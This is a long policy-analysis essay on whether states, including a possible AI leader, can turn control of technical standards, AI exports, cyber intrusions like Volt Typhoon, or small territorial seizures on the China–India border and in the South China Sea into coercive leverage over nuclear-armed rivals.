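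The 2004 suspension is a clear case of compellence between two nuclear powers. Washington made a specific demand, and Beijing publicly reversed a policy it had already announced. But the demand was near the bottom of the ladder, and the policy would have forced China's own factories, which assembled laptops for the world, to build for two standards. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, attributes the standard's failure to strong objections from foreign companies and others with a stake in the wireless market, so Washington's letter was only part of the pressure. China's arsenal probably made little difference to either side, since USTR settled a similar dispute that month with South Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, over a compulsory standard for mobile internet services.

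Chinese companies eventually did better by working within the international standard. A ranking reported by ip fray, a patent news site, puts Huawei first in patents for Wi-Fi 6, a later generation of the technology that WAPI was meant to replace in China.

### Huawei and 5G

According to MLex (2026), Huawei has more active, granted patent families declared relevant to 5G than any other company and leads in technical submissions to 3GPP. In counts from the early 2020s, it held about 14% of declared 5G patent families. Rühlig put the share of all Chinese companies at about a third, compared with 7% for 4G. These counts overstate how many patents a phone maker needs, because companies declare their own patents and nobody checks most of the claims.

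In 2018, the United States began pressing other governments to exclude Huawei's equipment, arguing that Beijing could order the company to spy on networks or shut them down. Huawei would need access to the equipment or its software updates to do either, and owning a patent in the 5G standard does not give it that access. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues also note that the bans were not directly about standards.

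| Country | Decision | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018 | Barred Huawei from 5G networks |
| Britain | July 2020 | Banned new purchases after 2020 and ordered removal from 5G by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | October 2020 | Barred Huawei from new 5G networks |
| India | May 2021 | Left Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials |
| Canada | May 2022 | Banned Huawei from 5G and ordered removal |
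| Germany | July 2024 | Agreed with operators to remove it from core networks by the end of 2026 |

In January 2020 Britain, a nuclear power, decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, despite American warnings about intelligence-sharing. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials then concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's products, and the government reversed its decision in July. The timing suggests that the chip controls mattered more than the earlier warnings, though many Conservative members of parliament also wanted a ban.

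Many countries in Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and South-East Asia kept buying from Huawei. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues mention South Africa, Indonesia and Cambodia as places where it was a leading builder of 5G networks. Huawei had about 31% of the world market for telecoms equipment in 2024, more than any other company. Its revenue that year was about 862 billion yuan (roughly $118 billion), slightly above the 2019 level.

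Huawei's patents earn far less. The company reported about $630 million in licensing revenue for 2024, around half of one per cent of its total revenue. LexisNexis (2026) puts the 5G licensing market at $15 billion a year, so Huawei's share would be only about 4% even if all its licensing revenue came from 5G. This is partly because large patent owners often exchange licences instead of paying each other in full.

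American networks still used Huawei's inventions after excluding its equipment. Huawei asked the American operator Verizon for more than $1 billion in patent fees in 2019, sued it the next year and settled in 2021. Senator Marco Rubio proposed a law to stop Huawei from seeking such damages in American courts. Congress didn't pass it, but a government that felt threatened could easily pass such a law.

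Courts also limit what patent owners can charge. On 1 May 2026 an English court and a Chinese court set different worldwide licence terms in the same dispute between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026). Each government has some power over royalties through its own courts, but neither can dictate them to the other.

The United States found that shutting Huawei out of the standards process hurt American companies too. After the government blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details with the company at standards meetings, and some stopped taking part. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow these discussions.

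Beijing used access to its market to help Huawei sell equipment. After Sweden banned Huawei, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a large China Mobile order fell from about 11% to 2%, but Sweden kept the ban.

### Exporting AI

The US government now hopes to make American AI the standard choice abroad. When the Commerce Department invited proposals for its American AI Exports Program in April 2026, a senior official said the aim was to build global AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration). Groups of companies had to offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

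The department received 78 applications and in November chose 33 packages, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and customers, and sellers get faster export reviews and help with federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support with single deals without offering every layer (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

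These figures measure what the United States is offering, and it is too early to know what foreign countries will buy. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Approving such deals would add little American influence.

Chinese companies sell complete packages too. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" products from Alibaba and Huawei, marketed as combining Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models. But Chinese AI has spread most widely through open-weight models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, slightly more than American models. By January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million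 downloads there. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller.

Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen model suggests that this kind of influence is limited. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. Alibaba gains reputation and developers who know its tools, but Singapore can keep its copy and continue modifying it. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, the harm to Singapore would be gradual, and Singapore could switch to another company's models.

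Hosted American models give Washington more direct control. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later. The episode gives buyers a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if it performs worse.

Formal AI standards offer even less leverage. ISO and IEC set up a joint AI committee in 2017, with the American standards body as its secretariat. Its best-known standard, published in 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI responsibly, but a company can ignore it unless a customer or regulator asks for a certificate. European standards bodies are writing specifications that companies can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. These will have more influence because companies that want to sell in Europe must comply with the Act, whether or not they use the specifications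 to do so.

Developers often settle on technical standards for AI before any committee votes. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation that several companies support. Chinese developers can use the protocol without paying royalties or asking permission, so its American origin gives Washington almost no leverage over them.

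### Income, influence or coercion

It is unclear whether any state has used control of a standard to extract an unrelated political concession. The dispute over WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, was about the standard itself. In 5G, the United States used chip controls and diplomatic pressure against Huawei, the company with the most patents, while China used access to its market to defend Huawei. Neither government used the 5G standard to win an unrelated concession.

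The Baltic electricity grid closely resembled Rühlig's railway example. Until February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania synchronized their grids with Russia's, and controllers in Moscow managed the shared frequency. The three countries feared that Russia would suddenly disconnect them, and they spent about €1.6 billion on joining the European grid to remove that danger. But there is little sign that the danger changed their policy on the war in Ukraine. They were among Ukraine's most generous supporters relative to the size of their economies. Russia never disconnected them, probably partly because its own exclave of Kaliningrad depended on the same system.

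Sceptics of using standards as a weapon point out that users can copy an open technology and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. When American controls cut Huawei off from Google's apps and services in 2019, it could still use the open part of Android, and it built its own operating system, HarmonyOS. But Huawei lost sales because customers outside China wanted Google's app store, which it couldn't copy. Its phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, although American chip controls caused much of that fall.

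Android therefore supports part of the sceptics' case. Its openness let Huawei keep making phones but didn't protect Huawei's access to the services that made people want them. An AI leader would similarly get most of its leverage from services it can withdraw, such as hosted models and security updates, and very little from a published protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", which makes sense because Washington can block future shipments. As with AI sanctions, this leverage would mostly affect third countries rather than the rival. A leader could still isolate a rival if enough of those countries depended on the leader's AI and valued it more than their trade with the rival.

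## Cyber pressure: Volt Typhoon and the problem of deniable threats

It is harder for a rival to keep an AI leader's hackers out of its networks than to refuse to buy the leader's models. In May 2023 the United States accused Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, of breaking into American infrastructure, and it later said the group was preparing to disrupt water, power and transport in a crisis. China denies this in public. If the purpose is to pressure Washington, the denials make that harder, because a government can't give in to a threat without knowing who is making it and what they want.

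### Why hidden threats are weak

Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, set out what coercion needs. The threat has to be clear and believable, resisting has to cost the target more than giving in, and the target needs some assurance that the harm will stop if it complies. (Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and co-wrote the CSIS paper on AI and grand strategy.)

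Suppose a city loses power for a day. Its government first has to work out whether the cause was a fault, a criminal gang or a foreign state. If a foreign state did it and says nothing, the government doesn't know what to concede. And if it guesses right and concedes, it can't check that the hackers have left.

An anonymous threat can still work. Ransomware gangs hide their names and still collect money, because the victim knows the price and often gets its files back. Governments can rarely do the same, because a political demand reveals who is making it. Hardly anyone except China, for example, would ask Washington to stop arming Taiwan. A state that wants to stay hidden therefore has to make its demand vague as well. RAND's *Fighting Shadows in the Dark* (Hodgson, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found that states often try to coerce their neighbours this way, working through proxies, denying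 responsibility and making no clear demand.

Cyber threats also become weaker the more precisely a hacker proves them, whereas a country that parades a missile still has the missile afterwards. If China told Washington which water plant it could shut down, engineers would start closing off the access that day.

War on the Rocks' *Swaggering in Cyberspace* disputes the conventional conclusion that this makes cyber coercion unworkable. A state with access to many targets can lose some of it and still be able to attack. Suppose it has access to 100 utilities, and publicity gives defenders a 95% chance of removing that access at each one. The state keeps access to five on average, and if the clean-ups are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of keeping access to at least one. If it started with access to only one utility, it would have a 5% chance of keeping it. Real clean-ups aren't independent,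 because a single fix to a widely used product can remove access to many utilities at once.

Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyber power has limited coercive value alone and is more effective when a state combines it with other pressure. They assessed six strategies and thought three could work: wearing the target down, denying it the means to fight, and cutting its leaders off from their forces. They were doubtful about intimidation, punishment and gradually raising the risk. The three promising strategies all weaken the target directly, so they depend less on whether it understands the message.

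### The case for signalling in secret

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that secret acts can carry a message that the other side understands and believes. They cite Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which he hid from Americans but could not hide from the people he was bombing. Such an operation is believable because it uses up resources, invites retaliation and could cause a scandal at home.

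Secrecy also lets a target give in without publicly backing down, which is what makes compellence hard. In 1962 John F. Kennedy promised privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which he found much easier than promising it publicly. A government that received a secret threat could likewise change its policy and give another reason for the change.

This argument works better for bombing than for cyber operations. An air raid is clearly an attack, but a defender who finds an intruder in its network often can't tell spying from sabotage, let alone recognise the intrusion as a warning.

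### What American agencies found

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's known break-ins to mid-2021, on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. When Microsoft and intelligence agencies from five English-speaking countries exposed the group in May 2023, Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that the group meant to build the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

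American agencies were much surer by February 2024. CISA (2024), the US agency for protecting infrastructure, said with the NSA and FBI that the group was positioning itself for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-signed the advisory. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* mentions that the hackers stayed in the American electric grid for 300 days.

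The agencies based their judgement mainly on the hackers' choice of targets. A small water utility has few secrets worth stealing, but disabling it could cut off water to a port or a military base. The hackers also put more effort into keeping their access than into collecting information. A second Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, spied on the calls and texts of senior American officials through telephone companies. The US government was embarrassed but regarded this as ordinary espionage, which it practises itself.

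The evidence that China was preparing for a war is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show that Beijing wanted Washington to know. Armed forces prepare many attacks they would prefer to keep secret, and the victims publicised this one.

### The Geneva meeting

American diplomats had complained before. In spring 2024, Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's cyber ambassador, said he and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had raised the matter in China, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*.

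The two sides met again in Geneva that December, a few weeks before Joe Biden left office. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) describes a half-day meeting of about a dozen officials. The Americans said that China didn't seem to understand how dangerous the intrusions were, or the extent to which the United States would view them as an act of war. They also expressed doubt that Xi Jinping and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

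Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The Biden White House and Donald Trump's transition team received detailed summaries.

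China publicly rejected the Journal's account. Geopolitechs' *China's Top Cyber Diplomat Pushes Back Against U.S. Cyberattack Accusations* reports an interview in which Wang complained that Washington made demands it didn't meet itself.

Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably say such a thing only on instructions from the top. If so, Wang's remark in Geneva was the kind of deliberate signal that Carson and Yarhi-Milo describe, private and easy to deny. But Wang was answering an accusation, and an irritated diplomat might also say, without instructions, that the United States should expect this if it arms Taiwan. The Americans in the room took the remark as a threat partly because they had come to discuss a threat.

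Even if Volt Typhoon was a deliberate signal, it suited deterrence better than compellence. A hint can convey "stay out of a war over Taiwan," but a demand to change policy in peacetime needs more detail. Washington could not tell whether China wanted fewer arms sales, fewer official visits or something else, and China apparently offered nothing in return.

### What the warning changed

American policy on Taiwan shows little sign of the cyber pressure. A year after Geneva, the Trump administration approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan, the largest package up to then. It had held back some military aid earlier in 2025, but its trade talks with Beijing at the time are a simpler explanation. The real test would be an American president's decision during a war over Taiwan.

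The American demand that China get out of U.S. infrastructure also failed. Washington had hinted at war if China used its access. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon has worked through a new covert network since late 2023 and relied on it more after the FBI disrupted an older one in early 2024. Researchers at the American company Lumen found the new network and have notified hundreds of victims. Sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities were also affected.

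American agencies have carried out other takedowns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* lists a 2025 operation that removed Chinese malware from more than 4,000 American computers, and an August 2026 operation against platforms that hackers had used to target NASA and the Federal Reserve. In *The Cyber Gap* (2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that such operations disrupted individual campaigns but did little to reduce China's capacity, and that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour.

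This record complicates the argument that a threat disappears once it is revealed. The group lost some of its access when it was exposed, but later replaced it. That persistence also makes the threat less useful for bargaining. If Beijing promised to withdraw from the networks in return for a concession on Taiwan, Washington could not confirm that it had done so. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* notes that, two years on, the United States still can't say with confidence that Salt Typhoon has left its telephone networks.

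Hacking may have helped China more by giving it information than by frightening anyone. CNAS (2025) describes how Chinese state-backed hackers impersonated the chairman of the House committee on China before trade talks, probably to learn about the American position. In December 2025, the press reported that Washington had shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect the trade truce. It seems that China's leverage came from its hold over rare earths, not from hacking, and that this leverage shielded its hackers from sanctions.

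### American access to Russian power networks

The United States has done something similar to Russia. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported in "U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid" that American hackers had placed potentially crippling code inside the Russian grid, partly as a warning. Russian hackers had earlier broken into American power companies.

Washington was far more open about it than Beijing. Officials told the newspaper that they had no national security objection to the story, which suggests that they wanted Moscow to read it. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes such disclosures as part of a wider pattern that included operations against Iran. Publicity makes a threat more believable because a government that has boasted of it loses face by doing nothing, but it also makes backing down harder.

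Trump spoiled the effect by calling the story untrue and its publication "a virtual act of treason". Two officials said they believed he had not received a detailed briefing on the code, for fear that he might cancel the operation or mention it to foreigners. In Geneva five years later, the Americans were also unsure how much Xi knew about Volt Typhoon. An operation is weak evidence of a leader's resolve if the leader doesn't know about it.

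| What coercion needs | China in American infrastructure | United States in Russia's grid |
|---|---|---|
| A known author | Publicly denied, privately hinted | Leaked by officials, denied by the president |
| A clear demand | Something about Taiwan | Roughly, leave American networks and elections alone |
| A believable threat | Access confirmed by the victims | Access reported in the press |
| Relief for complying | None offered | None offered |

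Russia has not blacked out American cities, but it hadn't before 2019 either. It also kept hacking, and in 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had spent months inside the networks of several American government departments. Neither country visibly changed its policy because of the other's access to its infrastructure.

### How often cyber operations win concessions

*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, counts 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Eleven, or 5.7%, were followed by a concession. Most of the eleven were costly, complex operations that damaged the target's systems, and states usually combined them with other kinds of pressure.

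The figure is low partly because the count includes espionage, which makes no demands and so can't win concessions. A later version of the data covers 272 operations up to 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption and 35 did more serious damage. If the 192 operations contained the same share of espionage, about 88 were something else, and the success rate among those would be roughly 12%. Many of the 88 were probably not attempts at coercion either. Hodgson and colleagues likewise found that coercive operations are a small subset of the total.

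As with sanctions, any public count would miss private threats that worked. *Cyber Strategy*, a hostile review in Comment Central, accuses the book of preferring remote judgements to direct observation. A dozen cases either way would change the result greatly.

A clear demand does seem to help. In 2014, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea attacked Sony Pictures and threatened cinemas over a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. Sony cancelled the release, then put the film out online and in some cinemas a week later. Although the hackers made their demand clear while hiding their identity, they won only a brief concession from a film studio.

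Practitioners tend to take cyber coercion more seriously than academics do, a gap Lonergan examined in a prize-winning article (Columbia SIPA, *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize*, 2026). The academics have better evidence about the past. But the operations in these counts took scarce experts months to prepare, and some operations no longer do.

### What AI has changed by late 2026

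By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

Patching has sped up as well. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller software makers have had more trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, which had 217 marked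 as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% had a fix, though that share should rise because some of the reports were recent.

A software fix only works once it is installed. Phones update themselves overnight, but a water plant may run decades-old equipment that its operator can't easily switch off to update it. AI will probably help defenders most in modern software and attackers most in old infrastructure, at least until utilities replace it.

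An AI leader with a large supply of unknown software flaws could demonstrate one and keep hundreds, so revealing its access would be less of a problem. But the supply wouldn't last. If the rival's models are three to eight months behind, they should find many of the same flaws within a year. The leader also uses much of the same software, so keeping a flaw secret leaves its own hospitals and power stations exposed, while telling the manufacturer helps the rival fix it.

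So far the American lead in AI has not made American infrastructure safe. Ferren and colleagues see a "widening asymmetry" in China's favour, because China can threaten systems Americans depend on while the United States lacks adequate defences and a credible deterrent. They blame insecure products, old equipment and unsteady policy, and a better model would not fix any of these by itself.

### Could a leader hold a whole country's infrastructure at risk?

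No operation so far has come close to the infrastructure-destroying cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, though some have done real but local damage. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours, but Ukraine did not change its policy. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) recounts how hackers backed by Iran disrupted water utilities in 2026, with at least 12 American states reporting attacks in July, and reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in August.

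AI agents could remove one obstacle by supplying the skilled labour needed to attack thousands of different systems at once. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems. If China led in AI, it would find most of them poorly defended, but would have to break into a great many electric utilities to black out the country. Two state companies run most of China's grid, so if the United States led, it would have fewer organisations to break into but would face much better-funded defenders.

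A leader would more likely aim at a few systems that matter in a particular war. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a 2026 exercise, an AI agent played the attacker in a Taiwan crisis. When the American side defended one set of systems, the agent moved to logistics software and corrupted the data planners used to schedule cargo. Slowing an American mobilisation is mainly denial, though CSIS calls this a theory of coercion.

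Lawyers usually judge whether a cyberattack counts as a use of force by its scale and effects. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) applies this test and warns leaders against calling every intrusion war. States have reacted to cyber operations more calmly than many people feared, but that evidence comes from thefts, brief outages and limited sabotage. It is a poor guide to how a country would react to losing power and water for weeks in winter. Thousands could die, and the government would have to ask whether the blackout was the start of something worse. American nuclear policy already leaves open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack of that size.

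Merely holding the access is different from using it, since China has held it for years without starting a war. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) discusses when such access might itself count as a threat of force. The United States said in Geneva that it could be an act of war, but responded with takedowns and legal action.

An AI leader could therefore probably threaten much of a rival's infrastructure and stay below the nuclear threshold as long as it didn't carry out the threat. But a threat to black out a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe for the same reason as a threat to bomb it. A smaller threat, such as cutting one city's power for a few hours, would be more believable, but a government that cares about Taiwan or any other core interest could put up with that.

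## Small territorial steps: the China–India border and the South China Sea

A threat fails if the target doesn't believe it or doesn't understand the demand. A state can avoid both problems by taking something small and leaving the other side to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. Strategists call this a *fait accompli*, and they call it *salami tactics* when a state does it repeatedly, in steps too small to be worth fighting over. China has used these tactics to gain ground from India, a nuclear power, and in the South China Sea, where the Philippines relies on an American promise of defence.

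### Why small losses are hard to resist

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) traces the term "salami tactics" to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s that he had got his rivals to slice away their own party. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, suspected that children invented the tactic. A child who has to stay out of the water dips its feet in from the bank, then stands in the water, then wades, and no single step seems worth a fight. Governments do something similar when their patrols cross a border. They can call the crossing a mistake if the patrol meets resistance, and use it as a precedent for the next patrol if it doesn't.

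Suppose a valley is worth 100 to its defender, and fighting would bring losses of 10 however much land is at stake. The defender will fight for the whole valley. But if an intruder takes it in twenty slices worth 5 each, no slice is worth the losses by itself. If fighting for the first slice might also save the other nineteen, which are worth 95 together, the defender should fight when it thinks the chance of saving them is more than about one in 19.

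Salami tactics work best against a defender that doesn't expect further seizures. Maass lists this among the conditions that make them attractive, along with retaliation that would do serious harm and a low chance that the target will reverse the gain. Nuclear weapons make retaliation more dangerous, which is the logic of the stability–instability paradox.

States gain territory by fait accompli far more often than by threats. *By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman, 2017) counted 112 such land grabs from 1918 to 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that got a state to hand over territory.

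The count leaves out private threats. Also, a seizure isn't always a lasting gain. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 and lost them within 11 weeks. In 1999, Pakistan lost the positions it had seized in Indian-held territory at Kargil. Britain's and India's nuclear weapons didn't deter the seizures, and both countries fought back with conventional forces.

Unclear ownership helps the side that moves first. Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. His 2026 book covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that states now tend to seize small areas and then try to avoid war, but that miscalculated seizures have started many of the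 wars since 1945. The motives often include domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, so the victim may not know whether the other side's leader ordered the move.

### Doklam and Ladakh

China and India have never agreed on their Himalayan border. Their troops patrol overlapping stretches of the 3,488-kilometre Line of Actual Control (LAC), and a 1996 agreement bars them from opening fire near it. China won a war there in 1962 and now has an economy nearly five times the size of India's.

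In June 2017 Chinese engineers began extending a road on the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim. The plateau overlooks the narrow strip of land that connects India to its north-eastern states. About 270 Indian soldiers crossed the border with two bulldozers and blocked the work. Schelling observed that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid a collision, and India left that chance to China. After 73 days both sides pulled back and the roadwork at that spot stopped. But Chinese troops stayed elsewhere on the plateau, and by late 2020 China had built a village nearby on land that Bhutan claims.

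In spring 2020 Chinese troops moved forward at several places in Ladakh, at the western end of the line, and blocked Indian patrols. On 15 June soldiers from the two sides fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese were killed, the first deaths in a border clash since 1975. That August India carried out its own fait accompli, occupying heights south of Pangong lake that overlooked a Chinese garrison. It gave them up six months later in exchange for a Chinese withdrawal from the north bank.

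The two armies separated one place at a time.

| Place | Date of agreement or withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan valley | July 2020 | Buffer zone that neither side patrols |
| Pangong lake | February 2021 | Buffer zone on the north bank; India left the southern heights |
| Gogra | August 2021 | Buffer zone |
| Hot Springs | September 2022 | Buffer zone |
| Depsang and Demchok | October 2024 | Both sides patrol again under agreed rules |

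The governments' accounts make it hard to say how much land changed hands. China said the Galwan valley was Chinese and that Indian troops had started the trouble by crossing the line. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said four days after the clash that nobody had entered Indian territory or captured an Indian post. That statement spared him from having to retake any land, but it undercut his diplomats, who were demanding that China go back to its positions of April 2020.

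According to an Indian press report that August, China controlled about 1,000 square kilometres, some 900 of them at Depsang. In early 2023 a police chief in Ladakh wrote that India no longer had a presence at 26 of its 65 patrol points in the area. If the press figures are roughly right, the 2024 agreement restored India's access to most of the area it had lost, and the lasting change covers about 100 square kilometres. Neither side patrols the buffer zones, but critics in India point out that the zones lie mainly on ground that Indian troops used to patrol, so an equal withdrawal still left India worse off.

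India also won a concession by waiting. For four years it refused to treat relations as normal while the standoff continued, and China reopened Depsang and Demchok without receiving any territory in return. India had demanded a full return to the situation of April 2020 but accepted less.

### The thaw and the new face-offs of 2026

India announced the patrolling agreement two days before Modi met President Xi Jinping in Russia. Direct flights resumed in October 2025. India's defence ministry assessed that China significantly reduced its deployment along the border in 2025 (Pasricha, 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*). In August 2026 diplomats discussed how to mark out the boundary (Waje, 2026, *India, China agree to use diplomatic, military channels 'to resolve' LAC issues*). Xi went to Delhi in September, his first visit to India in seven years.

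By then there was also tension at the other end of the line, near the village of Taksing in Arunachal Pradesh, almost all of which China claims. Bhattacharjya (2026), in *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*, reports that residents had seen Chinese troops and graffiti there since July. The state government dismissed the reports as rumours (The New Indian Express' *'Social media rumours'* (2026)), and in August the Indian army said it had lost no territory and still held every post (Prabhasakshi's *Vanakkam Poorvottar* (2026)).

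In October the head of India's border police confirmed a continuing face-off with China at multiple places in Arunachal Pradesh. Mithun MK, in *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal*, calls this the force's first public acknowledgement. The opposition Congress party alleged that India had lost patrol points, as in Ladakh.

According to *China's Arunachal Gambit* (Roy Chowdhury), China describes its patrols as routine, while India regards some as attempts to change the situation on the ground. But the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh called the incidents "transgression, not intrusion" and said that patrols crossed in both directions (Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs 'transgression, not intrusion'*).

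Generals from the two armies held talks from early September, and by late November a source told Bhattacharjya that de-escalation was visible. But on 5 December Mehta, in *‘We Want To Take Our Land Back’*, relayed a BBC report in which villagers said Chinese troops were occupying their grazing land and they couldn't bring their yaks down from the mountains. Nobody has independently confirmed this, but if true, it is a typical small territorial step. A few pastures matter greatly to herders but are hardly worth a war to the Indian government, which can plausibly describe the episode as a misunderstanding between patrols.

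### What China paid

The Indian goodwill China lost through its moves in Ladakh seems to be worth more than the land. Within months of the Galwan clash, India signed an agreement to share military mapping data with the United States and invited Australia to join the naval exercises it held with American and Japanese forces. India had been moving closer to Washington since at least 2005, and the clash sped this up. But India didn't become an American ally, and after President Donald Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, Modi had another reason to repair relations with Beijing.

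India also banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps two weeks after the clash, and hundreds more later. It made Chinese companies register with the government before they could bid for public contracts. It also kept and strictly applied a rule from April 2020, before the clash, that required approval for Chinese investment. None of this stopped Indians from buying Chinese goods. India's trade deficit with China reached a record $112 billion in the 2025–26 financial year, up from $99 billion a year earlier, according to a Congress party leader quoted by Mithun MK.

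The troops are probably the largest lasting expense. Each side sent tens of thousands of soldiers to the mountains after 2020. Even after the 2025 reductions, India's defence ministry counted ten brigade-sized Chinese forces along the line, perhaps 50,000 soldiers, and as many again in training areas. India has kept its own forces at full readiness and is building tunnels and all-weather roads. An analyst quoted by Bhattacharjya thinks India now has a military advantage in the terrain around Taksing.

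India has to pay for its troops on the border out of a much smaller economy than China's, and every division it keeps in the Himalayas is unavailable for use against Pakistan or in the Indian Ocean, where its navy competes with China's. Beijing may consider this a good trade-off. If so, India's balancing in response to China's border moves partly benefited China.

### The South China Sea

At sea, China's opponent was the Philippines, a weak country that the United States has promised since 1951 to help defend. Washington takes no side on who owns the disputed reefs, so it had to decide case by case which Chinese moves to resist.

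In April 2012 Chinese patrol ships stopped the Philippine navy from arresting Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, about 220 kilometres from the main Philippine island. American diplomats thought they had arranged for both sides to leave, but only the Philippine ships left, in June. China denied there was a deal and has controlled access to the shoal ever since. The United States did not try to reverse this.

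From late 2013 China dredged sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands and created about 13 square kilometres of land, where it built three military-grade runways and later placed missiles. The United States protested and sent warships past the new islands but did nothing to stop the dredgers. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's maritime claims, and China ignored the ruling. Inkstick's *Beneath the State Part II* cites the bases as a gain that another state could reverse only by acting more aggressively than China had. Sinking a dredger in 2014 would have been serious, but less so than capturing an airfield today, which would start a war.

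Washington did resist elsewhere. In 2016 President Barack Obama reportedly warned Xi not to build at Scarborough, and by the end of 2025 China had not built there. In 2019 the United States said publicly that its treaty covered armed attacks on Philippine forces, ships and aircraft anywhere in the South China Sea. China has since relied on water cannon, ramming and blocking.

At Second Thomas Shoal, a few Philippine marines live on a rusting warship that their navy deliberately ran aground in 1999. In June 2024 Chinese coastguards with knives and axes attacked a resupply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. But the marines stayed, and a month later the two governments agreed on terms for supplying them.

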